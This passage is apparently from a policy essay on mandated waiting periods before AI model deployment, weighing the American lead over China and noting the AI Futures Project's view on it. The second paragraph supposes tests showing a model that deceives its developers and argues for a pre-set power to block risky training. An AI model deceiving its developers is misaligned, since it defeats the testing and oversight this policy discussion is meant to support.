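Two or three waits would use up a six-month American lead over China if they slowed only American companies. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which learn partly from American models. That would preserve some of the lead, though Chinese companies could still catch up through their own discoveries.

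The waiting period also needs a rule for what happens if tests find a serious problem. If tests on day 60 show that a model deceives its developers, but the company can still use it on day 90, the law will have delayed the danger without providing a fallback. The government's proposed power to block risky training could provide one, if officials decide beforehand which test results would justify using it.
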